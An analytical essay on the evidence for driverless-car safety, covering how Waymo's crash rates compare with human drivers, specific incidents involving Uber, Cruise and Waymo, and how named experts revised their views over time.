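Researchers can test the benchmark with rear-end crashes. Each crash has a striking car and a struck car, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. How often a car is struck depends largely on how much it is driven, so researchers can use struck cars as a stand-in for mileage, a method called quasi-induced exposure.

In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that IIHS counted, Waymos struck the other vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. The ratio of striking to being struck was 0.15, and for human drivers it would be 1. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied the same method to driverless cars from all companies, using only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and found a ratio of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Neither ratio depends on Waymo's mileage or on estimates of human mileage.

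The same reasoning can be used to check Waymo's benchmark. It predicts 169 Waymos in rear-end crashes with injuries, of which about half, or 85, should have been struck from behind. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries in all. If the IIHS split between striking and struck cars holds for them, about 76 of the Waymos were struck, which is close to the prediction. If the benchmark were several times too high for every kind of crash, it would have predicted far more than 76.

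Abrupt braking could make this check unreliable. If Waymos brake harder than other drivers expect, those drivers will run into them more often, and the extra crashes could hide an inflated benchmark. Jang found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind, and takes this as a sign that the bias is absent. That conclusion seems premature, because a car can brake sharply and still be moving when it is hit. Even so, the bias would have to be large and about the right size to make the numbers match.

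### Who controls the data

Companies write their own crash reports, and the wording can influence people who rely on it. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify crashes from the companies' narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model, which read only the narratives, agreed in seven of the 26. Jang concludes that the model drifted toward the companies' framing. Narratives also leave things out. In 237 of 512 crashes for which another field of the report named a police agency, the narrative never mentioned the police and the model judged the crash too minor to report to them.

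Teoh and colleagues also relied on narratives, although they counted every recorded airbag deployment regardless of the narrative. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they judged too minor to report. If police were also involved in 16% of Waymo's 308 driverless crashes in that group, and all of those crashes should have counted, Waymo's total would rise from 64 to about 113, still 41% below the 192 expected at human rates. This is a harsh test, because when one car has nobody in it, police may well be called to a scrape that two people would otherwise settle between themselves.

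Outsiders can check much of how Waymo selected its data, because the company publishes a list of the crashes it counted and a map of where its cars drove. They can't check the mileage directly, but Waymo would have to be overstating it more than fivefold for the whole reduction in injury crashes to vanish. Waymo also files mileage with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Unreported crashes are a more realistic worry, since NHTSA penalized Cruise for failing to report a crash fully. A company could perhaps hide a few crashes this way, but to hide hundreds of injury crashes it would need the injured people and their doctors, lawyers and insurers to stay silent too.

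### Slow streets, empty cars and seat belts

Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets than human drivers do. In the IIHS study, almost half of the Waymo crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. None of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with about 20% of the human drivers' crashes, even after Teoh and colleagues had excluded freeways. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate separate crash rates for fast and slow roads because nobody publishes the mileage for each.

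Removing every human crash on roads known to have limits above 45 mph, while still counting the miles driven there, would cut the human rate to 3.27, and Waymo's would still be 61% lower. Slow streets probably affect the severity of crashes more than their number, and Waymo's adjustment for location captures only part of this effect. The adjustment also doesn't account for the time of day, which may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones, and driving late at night is generally more dangerous.

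Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Koopman estimates that about half of Waymo's California miles are driven empty, which is close to the newer state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In the driverless crashes Jang examined, somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

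Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The second point is stronger, because airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes, which would be unlikely if empty seats accounted for most of the injury reduction. Based on Jang's figures, if all of Waymo's crashes had been as likely to hurt someone as those with passengers, its injury rate would be roughly 1.6 times higher, and the reduction would be roughly 72% instead of 82%.

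Whether this correction belongs in the comparison is debatable. If an empty car crashes and nobody is hurt, a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should count that as a benefit, but a passenger deciding whether to ride in one should not.

In the IIHS study, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos had at least one passenger without a seat belt. Waymo's injury rates already include any harm this caused, so Henry Liu's concern about unbelted passengers matters mainly for predicting deaths from those rates.

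### Which human drivers to compare with

The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe", because it reflects how people drive, not how well they could. The average is the right benchmark for deciding whether a city's streets have become safer. But someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober, careful friend needs a comparison with careful drivers, for which there is much less evidence. In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's software prevented only two more of 16 collisions than the model of an attentive driver did.

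Professional drivers would be another natural benchmark for a taxi service, but Waymo says that no public source gives both the crashes and the mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made a narrower comparison, using records of Uber and other ride-hailing trips in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often than the human benchmark over roughly a million driverless miles, while Cruise crashed significantly more often over about three quarters of a million.

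The samples were small, but the Cruise result is still valuable because it did not favor the driverless cars. It shows that comparisons based on company crash reports can produce unfavorable results, which a skeptic might doubt, so favorable results from this method deserve more weight.

### More driving overall

Cheap robotaxis could also put more cars on the road, including empty ones on the way to their next passenger. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. This isn't quite the right test, because if every Waymo mile were an extra mile, taken by people who would otherwise have ridden a train or stayed at home, any Waymo crash would add to the total.

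Whether Waymo reduces the total number of crashes depends on the share of its miles that replace human driving. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so injury crashes fall if more than 18% of Waymo's miles replace human ones. If half of Waymo's miles are driven empty and replace nothing, at least 36% of its passenger miles must replace human ones. For all police-reportable crashes, the required share of passenger miles is about 63%, based on IIHS figures.

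The first condition looks easy to meet, but the second might not be met in a city where many riders switch from buses and trains. Minor crashes could then increase while injuries fell. Taxis with human drivers also drive empty between fares, so both thresholds are lower where a Waymo replaces one. Surveys asking riders how they would otherwise have traveled could resolve much of this uncertainty.

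### What Zoox's and Tesla's figures permit

Zoox doesn't publish its driverless mileage, as IIHS points out, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for it. Teoh and colleagues found 10 possibly police-reportable Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024. Zoox's crash rate would be a quarter of the human rate if it had driven 10 million miles, and two and a half times the human rate if it had driven one million. Even the right mileage wouldn't help much, because the study classed only Waymo and Cruise crashes as driverless, so Zoox's crashes in those years involved cars with safety drivers.

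Jang's method can include companies that don't disclose their mileage. Excluding Waymo, the ratio of striking to being struck for driverless cars was still low at 0.14, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. Cruise probably accounts for most of those crashes, so the result is weak evidence about Zoox, and it covers only one kind of crash. California's new mileage reports should eventually let researchers calculate a proper crash rate for any company that carries passengers there without a driver.

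Tesla's crash figures for customers using its supervised Full Self-Driving software measure how safely the software and an attentive human drive together. Suppose the software would crash once every 10,000 miles on its own, and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. The cars will then crash once every million miles. Software that is ten times safer, crashing once every 100,000 miles on its own, would have the same published rate if drivers prevented 90% of its crashes. To judge how safe a Tesla is with nobody in the driver's seat, outsiders would need data on the miles its cars have driven that way and the crashes that happened during them.

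## Single incidents and investigations

Autonomous cars with a low crash rate can still have a serious fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Investigators can sometimes find that fault by examining a single incident closely. They may also learn that every car in the fleet shares it, or that the company's account of its own cars can't be trusted.

### What one event can prove

Suppose a statistician is deciding whether a fleet crashes at the human rate or at twice that rate. One more crash is twice as probable if the rate is doubled, so it can at most double the odds that the fleet is worse. But if a company claims that its cars never drive past a stopped school bus, one genuine video of a car doing so refutes the claim.

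Averages describe random failures well. Tires burst and sensors burn out at fairly steady rates, and one burst tire reveals little about the next car. A design fault, however, can produce the same wrong action in any car with that design that meets the triggering situation. If that situation is rare or seldom ends badly, the fault can go unnoticed in the average for years.

A hypothetical fleet drives 4 million miles a week and, like Waymo's, has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It meets 500 stopped school buses a week and, because of a design fault, passes 25 of them. If one pass in 5,000 hits a child, the fault injures one child every 200 weeks, while the fleet has about 536 injury crashes in that time. Nobody could detect the fault from the crash rate, though it endangers children 25 times a week.

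### Uber in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, published its findings in 2019.

The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labeled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn, and with each new label it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

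Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by the time of the fatal crash. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have about a 4% chance of a fatal crash over that distance, so the crash alone was reason to suspect that Uber's cars were more dangerous, but not much more than that. The investigation's findings about the software's design were far stronger evidence, because the same software would have been used around anyone else crossing mid-block.

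The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one and disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A careful expert should have concluded that Uber's testing program was unsafe. The crash was much weaker evidence about other companies, which had different software and procedures.

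Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary. Uber replayed the crash with revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But a replay of a known crash is an easy test to pass. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 without having run a driverless service.

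### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it followed its standard response and pulled over. The woman survived, but the car rolled 20 feet to the curb with her pinned underneath. Zipper notes that a human driver would probably have stayed put.

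Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. It estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million miles without anyone at the wheel. At the estimated rate, a fleet with this fault had a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a crash.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with regulators. Cruise's representatives had relied on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. In 2024 Cruise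 admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

The fact that Cruise withheld information should have mattered to a careful expert at least as much as the dragging. Suppose she had first put the chance that Cruise's safety figures were misleading at 5%, then raised it to 30%. If e is that chance, a favorable figure from Cruise can carry a likelihood ratio of at most 1/e, so the limit would fall from 20 to about 3.3. The lower limit also applies to figures that Cruise published before the crash, including its excellent disengagement counts.

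Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one. The company resumed testing with people at the wheel, but General Motors closed it before it returned to driverless service, so there is no data from driverless operation on whether the fix works.

### Waymo and the school buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its trouble with school buses to a software release dated August 20, 2025. The release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. All 3,067 cars had this fault. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on September 22.

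Missy Cummings was therefore right to suspect a flawed update. Waymo had already told NHTSA that an update had caused this fault when Trent Victor told Zipper that every major update goes through testing and a readiness review. If this release went through those checks, they failed to catch the fault.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo based on a single news report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had probably done this before. Austin's school district later documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

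Waymo updated all its cars between November 5 and 17. In December it announced a recall, called its recent fixes sufficient, and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations. A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the recall.

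One of the later cases had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on January 12 and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

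Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, looked into the Austin cases and said people were treating different situations as the same. The January case supports him. He also told KQED, in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that because Waymo can patch its software, the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice", but a patch to the car's prediction software can't prevent a remote worker from giving the wrong answer.

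In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. That alone doesn't show that the fix failed. Waymo drove several times as many miles in the year after the fix as it had with the original fault, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it cut incidents per mile by three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total count is hidden, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school-bus citation since March. This claim and NHTSA's finding could both be true if most of the later incidents happened that winter.

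The recall did not end the violations, though it may have fixed the original fault. By January, a careful expert should have lost some confidence in Waymo's ability to tell when a problem was solved. She had much less reason to revise her view of its crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road from between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl had minor injuries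 and walked to the curb.

Waymo said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the modeled driver would have hit her with more than five times the energy. But Wessling (2026) pointed out in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that Waymo had not released video of the crash, which made the claim difficult to verify.

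In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objected that Waymo's comparison begins only once the child is visible, by which point a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars would already have slowed down.

Waymo's own speeds show how much this could matter. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every meter. For the Waymo, it fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 before the car reached the girl. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so the same car, braking equally hard from the same spot, would have stopped short of her. For the modeled human, who braked later, the fall was 17² − 14² = 93, enough to stop from about 9.6 mph. (A slower human would probably have started braking farther from her, so the true figure is somewhat higher.)

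Riggs compared Waymo's cars with how people often drive. He said the cars follow the speed limit, while many people speed in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. Koopman was describing how people should drive, so both can be right.

Federal investigators are examining the question Koopman raised. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, and whether it kept to the posted speed limit. The NTSB's preliminary account, released in March, gives no probable cause, so there is no established fault and no fix to judge.

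A careful expert should treat the crash as very weak evidence about average safety but a good reason to ask how Waymo's cars choose their speed near schools. Waymo now has a model of a driver who anticipates trouble, and it could publish what that model would have done on 24th Street.

### The San Francisco power cut

During the power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars mostly behaved as Waymo had designed them to. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Some of these stops had ordinary causes, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. The first traffic lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty until about 5 p.m., when requests for remote assistance surged. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

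*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the backlog, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, in one case for much of a 53-minute call.

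If six incidents a day is typical, the 36 extra incidents that evening would raise the year's total by less than 2%, so they would barely change an annual average. Counting cars individually also leaves out how they affect each other. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move certain cars before the rest could leave.

On June 8, 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. An expert who knew this should have doubted that Waymo was ready for a larger emergency. After December, she should have lowered her confidence in the expansion claim and left her estimate of the crash rate almost unchanged.

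Waymo was slow to release the facts, but it did not mislead regulators the way Cruise had. On January 9 it claimed that its stoppage data were confidential, then published the totals three weeks later. San Francisco still lacks the location and duration of each stop. Waymo also knew of only two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. This discrepancy is a reason to want the detailed data, but it could easily be an honest mistake.

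Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so its cars should send fewer questions. San Francisco asked regulators to require emergency plans, including drills, that scale with the size of each fleet. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue that the new rules needed to address. Only another large outage or a realistic drill can show whether the changes work.

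### Do experts overreact to vivid events?

A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that are less safe in a few rare situations if they greatly reduced deaths overall. Koopman answered that it would take years to learn the net effect, and that society would judge robotaxis incident by incident in the meantime, even if this was not the best approach on utilitarian grounds. He may be right about society, but that doesn't show that experts should judge the cars the same way.

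Some incidents reveal a flaw in the process that is supposed to keep autonomous cars safe. A first failure is usually weak evidence of such a flaw, since even good engineers miss things. A repeat after the company has declared the fault fixed is stronger evidence. Suppose a fault recurs after 10% of fixes at companies with a sound process, and after 50% at companies with a poor one. One recurrence then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and an expert who initially saw a 20% chance that the process was poor should raise it to 56%.

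This test applies to Waymo's 2026 recalls. In May it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars could slow for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but not stop. That is weak evidence of a poor process, because a company that monitors its fleet well will also find and report faults. The June recall over freeway construction zones is more troubling, because cars entered another closed work zone in November. Similar incidents also continued after the recall over school buses.

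Other vivid events deserve much less weight. In October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular neighborhood cat in San Francisco, and people called for stricter regulation. The death alone showed little about Waymo's safety process. The same is true of the fatal crashes in which a Waymo was hit while slowing or standing in traffic. The five cases in this section are a biased sample, since incidents that reveal no deeper problem are soon forgotten. An expert who remembers only cases like Uber and Cruise will overestimate how often a shocking event reveals one.

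Overreaction is a greater danger when choosing a remedy. By Waymo's own figures, taking its whole fleet off the road for a month would cause about 20 additional injury crashes if half its miles replace human driving. An expert who has lost confidence in how the cars handle one situation can ask for a restriction on that situation alone, as California's DMV did with its freeway ban. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta made an even smaller request, that Waymo offer no rides while children were arriving at school or going home.

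## How named experts responded over time

Several of the experts quoted so far have published their views on driverless cars for years, so a reader can compare the evidence they asked for with what they said once some of it was available.

### Rodney Brooks and the word "driverless"

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a table of dated forecasts. Five concerned driverless taxis in the United States, and each gave the earliest year he thought the service could exist.

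| Service | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 |
| Ten major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 |
| Fifty of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 |
| One major city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the service area | 2032 |
| All streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 |

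Brooks wanted a working service of each kind as evidence. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reprints his notes from earlier years. In January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". He made this objection to remote staff before Waymo first carried riders without safety drivers that summer, so he did not invent it to dismiss Waymo.

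In January 2024, after Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, Brooks wrote that Cruise's service had not been driverless and that one had to assume the same of Waymo's. This went further than his 2019 note, which ruled out remote driving. Most of the help in question is advice to a car that keeps driving itself. Brooks now acknowledges that such advice is different from remote driving.

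In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest. He still didn't count it, because it used remote staff and its cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. He took two dozen Waymo rides that year, and the car rarely dropped him at his door. That November he walked at an empty Waymo three times to stop it from squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. He infers that a remote worker eventually turned the car around. This is only one anecdote, but crash and disengagement counts would not have included it.

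In March 2025, Brooks wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the key metric for self-driving cars would be the human intervention rate, "as that will determine profitability". He was asking whether the business could last, not whether the cars are safe. Waymo doesn't publish the rate, and Brooks gave no source when he wrote that people believe the cars get help every few miles, so the evidence he asked for is still unavailable.

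In mid-2026, Brooks relaxed the definition behind his fifty-city forecast. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he decided that a service with remote operators could count, "since the world has changed out from under me", but one with an employee in a front seat still could not. The change put his forecast at little risk. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and saw no way for it to reach fifty in 2027. Waymo passed ten by September, but even from 14 cities it would have to more than triple in a year to reach fifty.

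Brooks left the 2032 forecast open, though it would be a harder test of the relaxed definition. If remote help no longer disqualifies a service, the forecast was wrong by about eight years, unless Waymo's choice of stopping places still disqualifies its service. Consistent scoring would use the same definition for both forecasts.

"No earlier than" forecasts also favor a pessimist, because they fail only if the technology arrives early. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a nearly perfect record today. Brooks seems aware of this, since in 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for two forecasts that had held up only because nobody was working on the technology.

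He also has a small stake in a strict definition. His company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots, which he contrasts with Waymo's cars because the robots run without remote operators.

### Phil Koopman's rising mileage

On October 24, 2023, the day California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Koopman (2023) gave San Francisco's county transportation authority a list of claims he considered overstated. One was the claim of 5 million test miles, to which he replied that proof of saving lives "requires 100+ million miles". He also warned in the slides that "one bad day cancels a lot of good days".

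Koopman's estimate of 20 years without a death followed on June 17, 2024. It assumed about 250,000 miles of driving a week, a fleet that stayed the same size, no deaths, and no software update that ever introduced a new fault. He considered the last assumption wildly favorable to Waymo. He also wrote that safety at scale was "the biggest question" and would remain open for many years even if the fleet grew.

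Two years after Koopman published his figure, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, about 16 times the rate he had assumed, and it probably passed 300 million miles in August 2026. Koopman had described his figure as a calculation at current rates, but he put "the next 20 years" in the subtitle, and many readers would have taken it as a forecast. He could have added at the time that a fleet doubling its mileage every year would reach 300 million miles in between four and five years.

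The other condition also failed, because Waymo's cars have been in three fatal crashes, though nobody has shown that they caused any of them. With three fatal crashes, the formula Koopman used in 2024 requires 775 million miles, and Waymo had driven about 307 million when the third happened. In 2026, Yoshida and Koopman wrote in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that the industry was still "hundreds of millions of miles" from knowing whether robotaxis would save lives. That agrees with Koopman's 2024 formula if every fatal crash counts, whatever its cause.

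By January 2026 Koopman was also saying that a clear comparison with human drivers would take around 2 billion miles. One way to reach a figure of that size is to start from a human rate of one death per 100 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would then have 20 deaths in 2 billion miles, on average. To show with 95% confidence that it was safer, a fleet would need 12 or fewer. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 79% chance of doing so, close to the 80% researchers often aim for when planning a trial. A fleet only 20% safer would have about a 19% chance. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would need about eight more years to reach 2 billion miles.

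Koopman raised his requirement from 100 million miles to 300 million and then to 2 billion. He announced each new figure before Waymo had reached the last one, though the increases can look like a response to its progress. Waymo had driven fewer than 50 million miles in June 2024 and about 170 million when the 2 billion figure appeared in Zipper's article. The last two figures also differ in what they assume about deaths. A fleet would need at least 300 million miles if nobody dies, and probably 2 billion if some people do.

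He has also proposed a way of counting deaths that helps Waymo. A crash with one death and three vehicles counts as a third of a death for each vehicle. Waymo's first two fatal crashes then count as 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 270 million, compared with one per 80 million for human drivers. Two crashes are far too few to prove anything, but his proposing this method suggests that he isn't determined to keep Waymo from passing.

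### Koopman's other conditions

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a lower rate of harm "table stakes", the minimum a company must show before anyone considers anything else. He imagines a country in which driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He expects the public to reject those cars despite the 30,000 lives saved each year.

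He therefore proposes several thresholds, each of which a fleet must meet, so that a very good result on one cannot compensate for failing another. (He borrows the approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing.) The existing evidence on Waymo gives mixed results:

- Net harm no worse than human drivers cause: Waymo very probably meets this for injuries. For deaths, nobody knows.
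- Defensive driving as good as a competent professional's: the evidence is thin, and federal investigators are examining this question in the Santa Monica crash.
- No shift of risk onto a vulnerable group: Waymo's own figures are favorable for pedestrians and cyclists, but they don't separate out children near schools.
- No unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls: Waymo failed this in November, when its cars again entered a closed work zone.
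- Obedience to road rules, except where there is a good reason to depart from them: the school bus violations count against Waymo.

These thresholds mostly concern the failure-mode claim. Koopman raised this claim before the crash figures improved, since his 2023 slides already warned about bad days and software defects. Most of the thresholds have no number attached, which is a weakness because a company could fix a great deal without anyone being able to say that it had passed. He and Yoshida do ask for something more concrete that Waymo could supply now, a public dashboard that explains each incident and tracks whether the fix worked.

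They also want evidence that a car can recognize an unfamiliar situation early enough to stop safely and call for help. They no longer expect any company to find every rare case in advance. Unlike Brooks, another prominent skeptic, they consider it "an irrelevant preconception" that a car which needs human help isn't really autonomous. Like Brooks, though, they want companies to be open about the remote staff who provide that help.

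Koopman is less convincing on injuries. He and Yoshida grant only "an apparent reduction in collisions". The podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) was released on September 30, two months after IIHS published its count. Its objections to "safer than humans" headlines include empty cars, selective reporting and human benchmarks from the pandemic years. Some of these have partial answers. For example, IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers over the same years, and airbag crashes fell as much as injuries even though airbags deploy in empty cars. It would help if Koopman said whether he accepts that Waymo's cars currently injure fewer people per mile, since a skeptic could accept this and keep every other objection.

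### Missy Cummings and Henry Liu

Waymo has not published how often its cars receive remote help, so Cummings has had no reason to drop the objection she raised in late 2025.

She correctly suspected that a software update played a part in the school bus violations. This shows that her suspicions are specific enough for evidence to confirm or refute, though she could still be wrong about remote staff.

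In January 2026, Liu told Zipper that he couldn't yet judge Waymo's safety, but he was "quite confident" that self-driven trips would eventually be significantly safer. That confidence suggests his doubt was about the evidence rather than hostility to the technology. He wanted designed experiments, an unbiased analysis, and comparisons that account for software versions, since a record that runs from version 1.0 to 3.0 doesn't show how safe any one version is.

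That July, IIHS supplied much of the unbiased analysis, though it relied on Waymo's mileage figures. Nobody has supplied the designed experiments. If Liu considers IIHS independent enough, he should now be more confident about average crash rates, but his doubts about particular situations and new software should hardly change. His January remarks and Cummings's predate the study, so they can't show how either responded to it.

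### The Insurance Institute reaches a verdict

In January 2026 Joseph Young, a spokesman for IIHS, said researchers talked only about Waymo because it had driven enough to study and volunteered its mileage, while Zoox and Tesla had released too little data for "any conclusions". Young also warned that the overall benefit of robotaxis would depend on whether they drew people away from trains.

Six months later, IIHS had done its own count, and its president, David Harkey, accepted the average claim for Waymo at its present scale. Eric Teoh, who led the study, called the results "encouraging signs for the future of driverless vehicles" and asked for better data collection. IIHS drew no conclusion about Zoox or Tesla, consistent with what Young had said. This is the clearest case here of moving about as far as the evidence allows, although IIHS had no earlier verdict to retract.

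Other people interpreted the study according to the standard they already held. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. A day later, Streetsblog USA published *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), a headline suggesting that people had asked too little of the cars. Neither disputed the 68% figure. When both sides already accept a number, another study of the same kind will do little to resolve their disagreement.

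### People who became confident

In December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw Waymo's record as "a public health breakthrough" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*). He noted several caveats but argued for expanding driverless cars quickly. He compared the data, from roughly 100 million rider-only miles, to results so good that researchers stop a medical trial early and give everyone the treatment.

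Slotkin's comparison to a medical trial stopped early is partly apt. Waymo's reduction in injuries is far too large to be luck, and if the cars prevent injuries, delay means more people get hurt. But researchers who stop a trial early normally follow a rule written in advance, and an independent board reviews the data. They also assign patients at random and keep the drug the same throughout, whereas Waymo chose where its cars drove and kept changing their software. Slotkin's argument is strong for streets like those in Waymo's record but weaker for a rapid national expansion because, as Pixel Envy pointed out, the data came from four warm cities with almost no snow.

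CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust* (2025) responded by calling for far more driving. Billions of miles would help measure the effect on deaths, but for injuries, checking the existing result is more important than adding mileage.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced an argument that uses the medical comparison to support the other side. A drug company whose trial harms someone can't escape regulation by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier found the arguments on both sides compelling and didn't choose between them. The arguments are compatible, because a treatment can work while its maker still owes the public an account of each injury.

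*Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, a Second Thoughts essay by a technology writer rather than a safety expert, gives a clearer record of someone waiting for evidence. The writer found Swiss Re's first study of Waymo promising but too limited, then concluded after a second, much larger study that virtually eliminating traffic injuries and deaths was "within our grasp". The larger study justified more confidence, but the conclusion went too far. A 92% reduction in injury claims leaves 8% of them even if it holds on every road, and neither study had enough miles to measure deaths.

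None of the safety engineers discussed here has plainly said in print that they used to doubt the cars and that a particular study changed their mind. The recorded shifts toward confidence are partial, like Brooks's, or come from people outside the field.

### Former optimists

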